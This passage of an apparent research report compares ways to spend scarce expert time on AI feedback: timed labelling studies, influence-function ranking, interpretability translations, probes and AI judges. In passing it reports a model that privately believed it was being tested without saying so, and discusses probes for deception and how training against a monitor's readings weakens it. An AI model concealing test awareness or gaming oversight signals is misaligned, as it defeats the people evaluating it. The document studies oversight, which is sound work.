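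The objection does not apply to a signal used only for evaluation, which is the use its supporters want to protect. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained language models to translate internal activity into text without human labels. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the translations revealed cases where the model believed it was being tested but did not say so. However, even an evaluation can lose its independence if a developer trains twenty versions and releases the one with the best reading, because this selects for good readings as well as good behaviour.

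### The expert time an untouched check takes

A held-back check needs labels that were not used in training. The expert has to choose the outputs to label at random, because the outputs the probe flags give no information about the faults it misses.

Suppose an expert wants to estimate what share of false references a probe catches. With 100 false references and a true share of 80%, the standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 100), or 4 percentage points, so the estimate will usually be within about 8 points of the true share. If 23% of references are false, the expert has to look up about 435 to find 100 false ones. At two minutes each, that takes 14.5 hours, more than a third of a 40-hour budget. The check takes longer as the correction makes false references rarer. If only 2% are false, the expert has to look up 5,000, which takes 167 hours.

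Developers can reuse some of this work. Experts label texts rather than internal activity, so a developer can run the same labelled texts through each new version of the model and fit a new probe without more expert time. Wehner and Fritz used 550 labelled examples per probe, which would take an expert about 18 hours to label at the same rate. But the old texts may not contain the new model's mistakes, so the expert still has to label some new outputs after each round of training.

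The expert can save most of this time where an outside record settles the question. For example, a developer could train the assistant on probes and test it against the paper indexes that Topaz and colleagues searched. The expert would then need to check only what the indexes cannot show, such as whether a real paper supports the claim. No outside record shows whether a model believes what it writes, so an internal check that has been kept out of training is worth far more of the expert's time when the concern is deception.

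## How much expert time each kind of judgement takes

The 14.5-hour estimate for an independent check of a probe is based on an assumed two minutes per reference. Comparing methods by the number of labels instead of the expert's time can reverse the result. For example, a method that needs 100 labels at one minute each takes 100 minutes, twice as long as one that needs 200 labels at 15 seconds each.

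Label counts can also mislead when the kind of label stays the same, because active learning tends to pick hard items. Beck, Killamsetty and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Active Learning*, had volunteers label images with the help of suggestions that were right half of the time. On most of the four image collections, replacing a wrong suggestion took three to four times as long as confirming a right one. They therefore write the cost of a set of labels as

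cost = c_v × (number of right suggestions) + c_a × (number of wrong suggestions)

where c_v is the time to verify a suggestion and c_a the time to assign a new label. Suppose these take 10 and 30 seconds, and the model's suggestions are right for 90% of random items but only 50% of the items that uncertainty sampling picks. An average item then takes 12 seconds with random selection and 20 with uncertainty sampling, so active learning has to cut the number of labels by 40% just to break even.

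### Words and documents

Researchers in text classification were among the first to time different kinds of feedback. In *Active Learning with Feedback on Both Features and Instances*, Raghavan, Madani and Jones (2006) had people judge both documents and single words or short phrases for five tasks, such as telling baseball posts from hockey posts. Judging a word or phrase took 2.8 seconds on average, while judging a document took 14.3 seconds, about five times as long.

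The researchers checked the judgements against the 20 most informative words for each task, which they identified using the complete labelled dataset. People found 65% of these words, and 58% of the words they marked were among the 20. A classifier trained on 50 labelled documents found only 38% of the 20.

The researchers then simulated a session in which the user repeatedly labels a document and marks the useful words in a list of ten. After seven documents, the word feedback had improved the classifier on all five tasks. But judging ten words takes about 28 seconds, twice as long as labelling a document, so seven full rounds could take as long as labelling 21 documents. It is therefore fairer to compare them with the study's results for 22 documents labelled without word feedback. The scores below are F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both missed items and false alarms.

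| Task | 7 documents plus words | 22 documents alone |
|---|---|---|
| Baseball or hockey | 0.60 | 0.63 |
| Cars or motorcycles | 0.60 | 0.71 |
| Company earnings | 0.73 | 0.80 |
| Middle East politics | 0.29 | 0.32 |
| Hurricane Mitch | 0.60 | 0.08 |

For roughly the same amount of time, judging documents alone gave better results on four of the five tasks. Judging words gave far better results on the fifth, where the classifier had learned almost nothing from 22 documents. The comparison may overstate the time needed for words, since people can probably skim a list faster than they can judge each word separately.

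*Active Learning by Labeling Features* (Druck, Settles and McCallum, 2009) tested, with real users, labelling words instead of whole examples. The tasks included dividing research references into fields such as author and book title, and dividing apartment advertisements in the same way. Labelling a word as typical of a field took 4 seconds, and skipping one took 2. In ten simulated minutes, labelling words gave 88.2% accuracy on the references, against 83.2% for labelling whole references. Three real users also did better with words. However, the software needed 3 to 6 minutes to retrain after every two minutes of labelling, and this wait should count as expert time unless the expert can do other work during it.

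In *Closing the Loop*, Settles (2011) largely removed the wait with DUALIST, a tool whose simpler classifier retrained quickly enough for interactive use. Five colleagues labelled three datasets for six minutes under each condition. Labelling a suggested word took them 3.2 seconds, typing in a new one 5.9 and labelling a document 10.8. In 13 of the 15 comparisons, labelling both words and documents gave better results than labelling documents alone. In one exception, the user supplied only four words and ignored all the tool's suggestions. In the other, 71% of the user's word labels belonged to one category, which biased the classifier. Users spent most of the first three minutes on words and then turned to documents, apparently because they had run out of obvious words.

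The words in these studies were input features that people could read, not components of a neural network. Anyone who follows baseball knows what "pitcher" suggests about a post. Judging a sparse autoencoder feature requires first working out what it responds to, usually from a set of passages, so three seconds is a poor estimate for components in general. Yuksekgonul and colleagues' volunteers took 34 seconds over a list of ten concepts, or about 3.4 seconds each, but those concepts already had names.

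The value of word feedback also depends on the task. Based on earlier timings, Arora and Nyberg (2011), in *Assessing Benefit from Feature Feedback in Active Learning for Text Classification*, assumed that marking the supporting passages doubles the time needed to label a document. They compared a set of documents that had only labels to a set half as large that also had marked passages. The largest possible gain from marking was significantly higher for recognising university staff home pages than for judging whether film reviews were positive.

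### Fewer labels without less time

Clancy, Bayer and Kozierok (2012) found in *Active Learning with a Human In The Loop* that the savings from active learning can vanish when measured by human effort. They were deciding whether to add active learning to the annotation software of their employer, MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation. The annotation task was to mark the names of people, places and organisations in news articles.

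In their simulations, choosing the sentences on which the model was least confident reduced the number of sentences needed for a given accuracy. Those sentences tended to be long, so the advantage shrank when the researchers counted words. When they counted the edits needed to correct the model's suggested marks, choosing by lowest confidence did worse than random choice, and choosing by smallest margin did no better than random.

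The decision to count edits came from a timed experiment in which eight colleagues corrected whole documents for 35 minutes and separate passages for another 35. The number of edits predicted the time taken better than the number of words or passages. Passages that were slow for one person were often quick for another. Working passage by passage looked more efficient per word but not per minute. MITRE left active learning out of the software.

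The timed experiment did not test active learning, because it did not use an active-learning rule to select the passages. The evidence against active learning therefore comes from a simulation that used the number of edits as a proxy for time and covered one task and two selection rules. Settles's users, by contrast, labelled documents faster when DUALIST chose them and also asked about words, taking 9.7 seconds per document against 12.3 seconds for random documents without word questions. They also made fewer errors on the selected documents, about 1 per session against 1.6.

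The difference probably arises because labelling a document takes one click however uncertain the model's prediction is, whereas an uncertain sentence full of names may need several edits. Checking citations is more like editing names, since an answer with five doubtful references requires five searches. A rule that picks the most doubtful answers may therefore also pick the slowest to check.

### Labels and explanations in equal time

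*ER-TEST* (Joshi, Chan and colleagues, 2022) compared labels with explanations under equal time budgets. The researchers first timed 178 crowdworkers on 200 sentences from film reviews. Labelling a sentence as positive or negative took 141 seconds on average, marking the words that supported a given label (the explanation) took 110, and doing both took 263. The researchers used these times to decide how many labels or explanations to add to a starting set of 1,000 labelled sentences. Thirty minutes was enough for 13 new labels, or for explanations of 16 existing ones. To train on the explanations, they added a term to the loss that pushed the model to rely on the marked words.

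On reviews from other sources, 30 minutes of explanations gave roughly the same accuracy as 24 hours of labels, while 48 hours of labels did better. The 24-hour comparison overstates the advantage of explanations, because small numbers of new labels slightly reduced accuracy and part of the 24 hours only made up for that loss. Joshi and colleagues suggest that the new annotators may have judged differently from the original ones.

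A second test used film reviews that other researchers had edited to change their meaning. The model was right about both the original and the edited version 71.8% of the time at the start and 72.2% after 30 minutes of explanations, a difference far smaller than the variation between training runs. After 48 hours, the rate was 73.4% with explanations and 77.1% with labels. The evidence for using explanations when time is short is therefore suggestive at best.

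Times from one study also don't transfer well to another. These crowdworkers took 141 seconds to label one sentence, while DUALIST's users labelled a whole document in 11 seconds. Pauses or slow task pages might explain part of the gap. Anyone planning expert time would do better to time a few judgements on the actual task than to borrow a figure from another study.

### Correcting the outputs of newer models

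*Comparison of Text-Based Inputs for Human-in-the-Loop Feedback* (Shahriari, Hashky and colleagues, 2026) tested four ways to correct descriptions of short videos. Participants answered yes or no, marked the wrong words, replaced them, or wrote free text. Each participant used one method for up to 100 videos in 30 minutes. Yes-or-no answers were fastest, followed by marking words. The two methods that involved typing were slowest, with no significant difference between them.

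The researchers then used the feedback to fine-tune two models that judge whether a description fits a video.

| Feedback | LLaVA-NeXT-Video | Video-LLaVA |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | 40% |
| Yes or no | 80% | 65% |
| Wrong words marked | 80% | 57% |
| Wrong words replaced | 84% | 68% |
| Free text | 90% | 75% |

Free-text feedback gave the highest accuracy, but yes-or-no answers achieved most of the gain in much less time. Marking which words were wrong took longer than answering yes or no, yet it gave worse results for Video-LLaVA and improved LLaVA-NeXT-Video only by a difference that disappears when the figures are rounded. These results are fragile because the test set contained only ten videos. The prompts also included the person's feedback, so a model could partly answer by reading that someone had called the description wrong. A citation assistant would not have that feedback when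 answering new questions.

The review *From Human Corrections to Learned Segmentations*, published in October 2026, collects timed studies of people correcting outlines in images. In one, a physician outlined 933 hearts in CT scans while a model learned from the corrections. The last ten took 122 seconds each, compared with 421 seconds by hand. These times come from one physician and exclude pauses of 20 seconds or more. In another study, two annotators had equal time to correct a model's outlines or to label images in full, and the resulting models did not differ significantly.

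The review also describes an experiment from 2003 in which ten people trained an image classifier by painting examples. They needed more than 10 minutes to reach the target accuracy with an algorithm that updated quickly, but 3 to 4 minutes with one that updated more slowly and generalised better. A slower algorithm can therefore save expert time if each correction improves the model more.

### Errors, fatigue and disagreement

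Judgements may become less accurate during a session. For the first three quarters of Shahriari and colleagues' sessions, free text scored highest for quality. In the last quarter it fell below both marking and replacing words, as participants wrote faster and less carefully. The sessions lasted at most 30 minutes, and the researchers had already excluded 13 of 149 people for poor work. Participants received course credit and had no stake in the model, so a committed expert might maintain quality for longer. But ten hours of work is equivalent to twenty such sessions, and an error rate measured in the first half hour may underestimate errors in the rest.

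Agreement between judges gives some indication of reliability. Researchers often measure it with kappa:

κ = (p_o − p_c) / (1 − p_c)

Here p_o is the share of items on which two people agree, and p_c is the share on which they would agree by chance. If they agree on 90% of items and would agree on 70% by chance, kappa is 0.67. Raghavan and colleagues found an average kappa of 0.68 for words, but it ranged from 0.50 for company earnings to 0.86 for Hurricane Mitch.

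The earnings task shows that one person can be good at one kind of judgement and bad at another. A user with no background in finance often confused articles about earnings with articles about acquisitions, but found 14 of the 20 most informative words, with five false alarms. Another user rejected "ct" and realised only after reading the documents that it stood for cents. Experts judging components would probably make fewer such mistakes if they first read some of the model's outputs.

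Judgements of training data and components can be unreliable too. The two raters in Habibi et al. agreed only moderately about training examples, and most of the volunteers in Yuksekgonul et al. failed to improve at least one of the models they edited.

Second opinions reduce errors but take more expert time. If three experts are each right 80% of the time and make independent mistakes, their majority is right 89.6% of the time. When there are plenty of other items to judge, using three experts per item is worthwhile only if a wrong judgement does at least about three times as much harm as a right one does good. But the team may run out of influential components to judge, and it could then sensibly use any remaining time to judge the same ones again.

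### Ten expert hours

The return formula from the first section multiplies the number of judgements that fit the budget by the chance that each is right and relevant, q, and by its average value, v. The table applies the formula to ten hours spent on the citation assistant at each of the three places. A right output judgement has a value of 1, and the other values are relative to it.

| | Outputs | Training data | Components |
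|---|---|---|---|
| Set-up time | 30 min (assumed) | 120 min (assumed) | 180 min (assumed) |
| Time per judgement | 2 min (assumed) | 4 min (assumed) | 3 min (assumed) |
| Right and relevant, q | 93% (measured) | 33% (borrowed) | 58% (borrowed) |
| Value, v | 1 (by definition) | 5 (assumed) | 5 (assumed) |
| Judgements made | 285 | 120 | 140 |
| Right and relevant judgements | 265 | 39 | 81 |
| Gain if errors only waste time | 265 | 195 | 406 |
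| Gain if errors do equal harm | 245 | 181 | 112 |

Only the 93% comes from a study of generated references. It is the share of automatic labels that Chen, Quan and colleagues' two experts agreed with, so it measures expert accuracy imperfectly. The figure for training data is 93% multiplied by 35%, the best rate at which Sindlinger and colleagues' top-ranked sentences mentioned both parts of a fact. The figure for components is the share of marked words that were among the 20 most informative in Raghavan and colleagues' study. Each training example would take 4 minutes because the expert would look up one reference in each of the two answers being compared.

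Components rank first if a wrong judgement only wastes time, but last if it does as much harm as a right one does good. In that case, the expert would have to judge components correctly about 68% of the time for them to match outputs. Counting harm makes little difference to outputs and training data because the expert rarely misjudges a relevant item, and the formula counts irrelevant training examples as wasted time rather than harm.

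Even if errors are harmless, judging components yields a smaller gain than judging outputs when experts need more than about 5 hours and 26 minutes of set-up time to learn to read features. The number of useful features may be a tighter limit. If only 67 are worth examining, as in SHIFT, the gain from components falls from 406 to 194, about the same as for training data.

Training data would overtake outputs if the examples were ranked well enough that about 48% of those shown to the expert were relevant. *Clean or Annotate* achieved 57% when searching for wrong labels, and at that rate the gain would be 318. Shortening the set-up would not be enough, since removing it entirely would raise the gain only to 244.

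The assumed values are the weakest inputs. If errors only waste time, a correct component judgement has to achieve at least 3.3 times as much as a correct output judgement for components to yield a larger gain than outputs, and a correct data judgement 6.8 times as much. The table also assumes that the last output judgement is as useful as the first. If half of the output judgements repeat what the model has already learned, the gain from outputs falls to 133, which is below the gains from both data and components when errors only waste time.

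A developer can limit the harm from wrong component judgements by testing each ablation and reversing those that damage the model. Testing is mostly computing work, but it needs reliably labelled answers, and labelling them may take expert time. Labelling 100 references for these tests would take 200 minutes at the assumed rate. With the 180 minutes of set-up, that would leave time for about 73 component judgements. Even if testing made every error harmless, the gain would be about 213, less than the 245 from judging outputs.

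## What changes as models grow

The ten-hour comparison assumed a fixed assistant, but developers keep replacing their models with larger ones, trained on more data and used for harder tasks. These changes have different effects on each term of the return formula, gain = ((T − S) / t) × q × v.

The total expert time, T, doesn't grow with the model. At two minutes each, 40 hours allows 1,200 judgements, which is 12% of 10,000 answers but only 0.12% of a million. The set-up time, S, hardly depends on model size if the expert judges outputs. If the expert works on components, much of the set-up has to be repeated for each new model, because its features may not match the old model's. The time per judgement, t, probably depends more on the task than on model size. Confirming that a paper exists takes minutes, while deciding whether it supports a claim in an unfamiliar field could take hours.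 The studies that timed people did not vary the size of the model, so any claim about how size affects t is extrapolation.

For training data, q can fall as the dataset grows. Suppose 100 examples cause a fault, and a ranking places them at the top along with one in every 10,000 unrelated examples. In a dataset of 100,000, about 10 unrelated examples join the 100 causes, so 91% of what the expert reads is relevant. In a dataset of 100 million, about 10,000 unrelated examples join them, and the share falls to 1%. If the number of causes grows in proportion to the dataset, the share stays at 91%, but the larger dataset then contains 100,000 causes, and repairing a few hundred of them would change little.

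In one experiment, good selection of the problems to label helped more as models grew. When Wang, Lu and colleagues labelled a fifth of their mathematics problems, their selection method beat random choice by 2.8 points on a model with 1.7 billion parameters, 4.9 points at 4 billion and 8.1 points at 8 billion. However, three sizes from one model family are weak evidence about much larger models. GRAFT worked on models with 135 million to 32 billion parameters, but the tasks changed along with the size, so those results don't show a trend.

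### Answers that no single expert can judge

A capable model can draw on several specialities in one answer, and no single expert may be able to say whether the answer is right. In *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision*, Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) propose a way to use complementary labels, their term for judgements from experts who can only rule answers out. A cardiologist, for instance, may be sure that a patient's illness is not cardiovascular without knowing what it is.

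The method applies to multiple-choice questions with K options, each in a different specialist's field. For every question, the developer picks one specialist at random and asks them whether the option in their field is correct. A "yes" gives an ordinary label, and a "no" gives a complementary one. The developer counts how often the model's answer differs from the option the specialist ruled out.

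Let A be the model's accuracy and r the share of complementary labels that its answers avoid. A right answer always avoids the ruled-out option. A wrong answer matches it with probability 1/(K − 1), because the random choice of specialist makes every wrong option equally likely to be the one ruled out. Therefore

r = 1 − (1 − A)/(K − 1), which gives A = (K − 1)r − (K − 2)

Suppose there are 400 questions with four options each. On average, specialists will say "yes" to 100 and "no" to 300, and they don't need to know the right answer to any of those 300. If the model chose the ruled-out option in 20 of the 300, then r = 280/300 = 0.933 and A = 3 × 0.933 − 2 = 0.80.

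The estimate is less precise than one from ordinary labels. With n complementary labels its standard error is

√((A + K − 2)(1 − A) / n)

or 4.3 percentage points here, compared with 2.3 for 300 ordinary labels. Matching the precision of ordinary labels takes 1 + (K − 2)/A times as many complementary ones, which is 3.5 times as many in this example. Yin and colleagues also combine the two kinds, giving more weight to the more precise estimate. Adding the 100 "yes" answers lowers the standard error to 2.9 points, about the same as for 186 ordinary labels. Asking 400 yes-or-no questions therefore saves time if each takes less than about 46% as long as a full answer. It may also be the only option when no single expert can give the full answer.

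The method becomes much more fragile as the number of specialities grows. The table assumes that the model's true accuracy is 80%.

| | 4 options | 20 options |
|---|---|---|
| Complementary labels needed to replace one ordinary label | 3.5 | 23.5 |
| Estimated accuracy if specialists make no mistakes | 80% | 80% |
| Estimated accuracy if 1% of the ruled-out options are right | 78% | 65% |

The formula multiplies r by K − 1, so it also multiplies the specialists' mistakes. With 20 options the multiplier is 19, so a 1% error rate would make a good model look mediocre.

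Yin and colleagues tested the method on finance and medical benchmarks. They also used the estimated accuracy to guide an automatic search for better AI agents, which improved the agents' performance. The method needs a list of options, so a developer would first have to turn an open-ended question into a choice, such as which of six disciplines published the paper that supports a claim.

### Ranking training data for larger models

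Influence functions become harder to compute as models grow because the Hessian has one row and one column for every parameter. Koh and Liang's network of 2,616 parameters has a Hessian with 6.8 million entries. A model with a billion parameters has one with 10¹⁸ entries, which would fill about 2 million terabytes at two bytes each. Inverting the matrix is harder still, since the work grows with the cube of the number of parameters.

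Researchers made the method usable on large language models by approximating the Hessian. *ZOIF* (He, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) lists several approximations, including a structured factorisation that Grosse and colleagues used in 2023. A common factorisation treats each layer separately and replaces its part of the Hessian with the Kronecker product of two much smaller matrices, which the developer can invert separately. A layer with 4,000 inputs and 4,000 outputs has 16 million weights. Its part of the Hessian has 256 trillion entries, but the two smaller matrices have 32 million in total. This factorisation ignores how parameters in different layers interact.

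That leaves the work of computing a gradient for every training example, and repeating it whenever the model changes. Su, Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Refreshing LESS, Selecting Better*, tested how much of this work a developer can skip. They used a simpler score than a full influence function:

score of example i = gᵢ · v

Here gᵢ is a compressed gradient for the example and v is the average gradient for a small set of target questions. Computing v takes little work, so it was updated at every stage of training, while old values of gᵢ were reused.

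After 40 more training steps, the old gradients gave almost the same overall ranking as new ones, with correlations between 0.952 and 0.991. But the top 10% of the old ranking missed 10 to 22% of the examples that were in the top 10% after a full recomputation. Su and colleagues therefore recomputed the gradients of only the top 30%, which restored the full top 10% in every setting and made the gradient stage about 3.5 times faster. Over four stages of training, the method computes an average of 1.9 gradients per example (1 + 3 × 0.3) instead of 4.

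The saving may reduce accuracy. Models trained on the selected data solved 4.3 percentage points fewer school mathematics problems than models trained on data chosen with full recomputation, but that gap is about one standard deviation between training runs, so it could be chance. The selection rule made a much larger difference. When Su and colleagues took the 1,000 top-scoring examples from an equal mix of mathematics problems and general instructions, all 1,000 were mathematics problems, and the trained model scored 13 points below one trained on random examples. With quotas for each source and prompt length, their method scored 12 points above random choice. An expert reading a ranked list could also see too little variety.

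He and colleagues reduce memory instead. Computing gradients requires storing the model's intermediate results, which for one 13-billion-parameter model takes more than 12 times the memory of simply running it. Their method only runs the model forward, in three steps:

1. It changes all the parameters slightly in random directions, records how the loss on the target questions changes, and uses this to estimate the average gradient.
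2. It searches for the direction d that the inverse Hessian would give for that gradient, again using only forward runs.
3. It moves the parameters a small distance α along d and measures how much the loss on each training example changes.

The last step replaces a gradient for every example with a subtraction:

influence of z ≈ −[L(z; θ + αd) − L(z; θ)] / α

The one-parameter model of checking times shows that this can work. The faulty record has a loss of 6.125 at θ = 1. The inverse Hessian gives the direction 1/7.5. A step of α = 0.1 in that direction moves the parameter to 1.013 and raises the loss to 6.313. The estimated influence is −1.88, and the exact formula gives −1.87.

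In models with billions of parameters, the random directions in the first two steps add noise, and the search in the second step may stop before it reaches the right direction. He and colleagues report that their method selected data about as useful as those from other methods, and that it used much less memory and a similar total computing time. Neither they nor Su and colleagues tested whether an expert could use the ranking to find the cause of a fault. Both methods make it practical to rank larger datasets for larger models, but they save computing resources rather than expert time. A less accurate ranking would also lower q.

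### From complete explanations to translations

In large models, examining internal activity is now a bigger obstacle to component feedback than recording it. In *Distributed Interpretability and Control for Large Language Models*, Desai, Huang and Zhu (2026) recorded and decoded the internal activity of an 8-billion-parameter model 33 to 42 times as fast as with their version of an earlier tool. They calculate that one type of activity from all 80 layers of a 70-billion-parameter model takes up about 2 gigabytes for a text of 1,500 tokens. That is nearly a billion numbers, far more than a person can examine.

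Sparse autoencoders reduce the amount experts would have to inspect, but not by enough. According to Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026), even short conversations can produce thousands to millions of feature activations, many of which concern syntax or particular words. In one layer of Pythia-70M, an average of 61 features were active on each token, so a 500-token answer would produce about 30,500 activations in that layer.

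One response is to average the activity over a whole answer before finding features. In Anthropic's example, a model wrongly named 95 as the highest number below 100 without a 9 in it. The strongest ordinary features concerned digits and arithmetic, but the strongest averaged feature concerned wrong answers to number puzzles. Claude Sonnet 4.6, used as a judge, preferred the averaged features as a description of an answer 77% of the time. The averaged features were worse for telling one answer from nine others, with 74% accuracy against 95% for ordinary features. An expert would have less to read but would lose details, such as which author's name was invented.

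Anthropic's interpretability team had long aimed to explain models completely by breaking them down into understandable components. In the team's announcement of December 3, 2026, Lindsey writes that it now concentrates on work likely to help AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. A complete explanation had proved difficult, while translating internal activity into text was more tractable. Another reason was that models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. OpenAI has reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Investigations of real incidents also often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar shift by Google DeepMind's team a year earlier.

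Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' translation tools use two copies of the model under study. One turns a piece of internal activity into a text description, and the other tries to reconstruct the activity from that text alone. Reinforcement learning trains both to make the reconstruction more accurate. The descriptions became more informative during training on all three Claude models tested. On a benchmark where AI agents had to investigate a deliberately misaligned model, those with this tool did better. But the training rewards accurate reconstruction and doesn't directly reward truthful or readable descriptions. Lindsey calls it increasingly urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy tools that monitor internal activity directly.

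For an expert, reading a sentence is probably faster than working out a feature from example passages, so S and t should fall. But q now depends on the translation as well as the expert. If 80% of translations are accurate and the expert judges 90% of those correctly, only 72% of judgements are sound. The expert can use a translation to diagnose the fault, but it doesn't identify a component to switch off, so the developer still has to find a way to correct the fault.

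### Whether larger models are harder to understand

Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) warn in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that the gap between what models can do and what people understand about how they do it may widen as models grow. Two other groups offer evidence against this forecast.

Cammarata argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that people can now understand most single neurons in models with up to trillions of parameters. On this view, many neurons in early networks looked incoherent because of flaws in the networks' design and weak tools for studying them. Almost no neurons in the last layer of one well-known image model were easy to interpret, but 99 to 100% were after ordinary improvements to the design, with the same size and training data. If this holds for language models, experts might not need autoencoders, which would reduce S and allow developers to edit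 the model directly. Marks and colleagues, by contrast, could interpret almost none of the neurons in Pythia-70M. Cammarata works at Goodfire, which sells interpretability tools, and describes the essay as an informal working hypothesis.

Guide Labs, another interpretability company, instead trained a model to use named concepts from the start. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, describe the result, Steerling-8B. They first built a library of more than 33,000 concepts and used software to label over a trillion tokens of text with them. They then added a layer just before the model's output that expresses the score of each possible next token as a sum:

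score = named concepts + unnamed concepts + remainder

A developer can see how much each named concept contributed to an output and strengthen or suppress that concept without retraining. For any passage the model writes, the software can also show which input words affected it and retrieve related training data. An expert could therefore start with an invented reference, check the concepts behind it, and then look at related training examples. These examples resemble the output, but that alone doesn't prove they caused it.

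Madsen and colleagues trained models with and without the concept layer over a thousandfold range of computing power. The concept layer made the models slightly worse, but the penalty did not grow with scale. Larger models predicted the concepts more accurately and relied more on them and less on the remainder. The researchers used results from the smaller models to predict Steerling-8B's loss to within 0.11 and to closely predict three of its four interpretability measures. They report that its average benchmark performance was within about 10% of that of similar-sized open models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computing power.

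The company's own researchers produced all of these results and chose the measures of interpretability. The measurements stop at 8 billion parameters, where the concept layer accounts for 4% of the model. The researchers' estimate that it would take up less than 1% of the largest models is an extrapolation. A developer has to choose this design before training begins, so it can't help an expert correct an existing assistant. It could save expert time mainly by letting successive models use the same named concepts, so an expert would not have to learn a new set of features each time.

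### What AI judges could take over

If experts can read only a tiny share of a model's answers, AI judges could make most of the judgements while experts write the criteria, check samples and settle disputes. Parts of this arrangement already exist. Prasad and colleagues had Gemini label about 5 million claims and checked just over 500 examples themselves.

Anthropic uses a similar first pass to detect misuse. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that asks Claude to assess each conversation immediately after responding. Claude states whether the request may be harmful, what kind of harm it involves and whether it refused, and gives a one-sentence reason and a priority score for human review. The assessment takes little computing power because the model has already processed the conversation. With Claude Fable 5, the system flagged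 78% of the conversations that a stronger AI classifier labeled potentially harmful, including 94% of the high-priority ones, and 1% of all others. It has also revealed large-scale misuse that other methods missed. Zhang and colleagues find that the assessments improve as the models do.

Suppose 5,000 of a million conversations are harmful. At these rates, the system would flag 3,900 of them and about 9,950 harmless ones. Reading all the flagged conversations at two minutes each would take 462 hours, compared with more than 33,000 hours for the full million. Because 462 hours still far exceeds a 40-hour budget, the priority score would determine which flagged conversations an expert sees. Nobody would review the 1,100 harmful conversations that the system missed.

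The figures measure agreement between two AI systems, not agreement with experts, so they can't reveal a kind of harm that both systems miss. Other evidence for AI judges has the same weakness. In the experiments with Qwen and Haiku, another language model took the expert's place, and the automated version of SHIFT agreed only moderately with human labels. The best support for the citation assistant is that two experts agreed with 93% of the automatic labels from Chen, Quan and colleagues. That test covered whether the details of a reference were right, which can mostly be checked against indexes, but not whether the cited paper supported the claim.

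### How an expert's mistakes would spread

When an expert labels examples for an AI judge, occasional slips do limited damage because the correct labels outnumber them, but a consistent mistake is worse. If the expert's criteria cover titles but not authors, the judge will approve every reference that gives a real paper's title with a false author list. At the rate that Topaz and colleagues found, it would wrongly approve about 48,000 of 100,000 references to real papers, while an expert with the same oversight would wrongly approve about 138 in 285 judgements. Training on the judge's scores would then reward the assistant for these errors at a scale no expert could match by hand.

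Auditing a sample is meant to catch such errors, but it becomes less informative as AI judges improve. If the judge is wrong on a share j of answers, the expert is wrong on a share e, and their errors are independent, they will disagree on

j(1 − e) + e(1 − j)

If the expert is wrong on 7% of answers (e = 7%), a judge that is wrong on 1% disagrees with the expert on 7.9%. The expert is wrong in 88% of those disagreements, so changing the judge to match the expert would usually make it worse. A judge that is wrong on 5% of answers disagrees with the expert on 11.3%. An audit of 300 answers could barely distinguish the two judges, because its standard error is about 1.6 points. Rechecking every disagreement would help, and for the better judge that means only about 24 answers. But if the same expert wrote the judge's criteria and performs the audit, the expert and the judge may make the same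 mistakes, which rechecking disagreements would miss.

Settling disputes between AI judges has a similar limitation. Suppose two judges each make a yes-or-no decision on 100,000 answers, and each is wrong 5% of the time.

| | Independent errors | Half of each judge's errors shared |
|---|---|---|
| Answers on which the judges disagree | 9,500 | 5,000 |
| Expert time to settle them at two minutes each | 317 hours | 167 hours |
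| Wrong answers on which they agree | 250 | 2,500 |

The second pair of judges needs about half as much expert time but leaves ten times as many undetected errors. Two judges that learned from the same expert's criteria are likely to resemble this pair. A low number of disputes is therefore poor evidence of accuracy, and it would be sensible to have an expert who did not write the criteria check a random sample of the answers the judges agree on.
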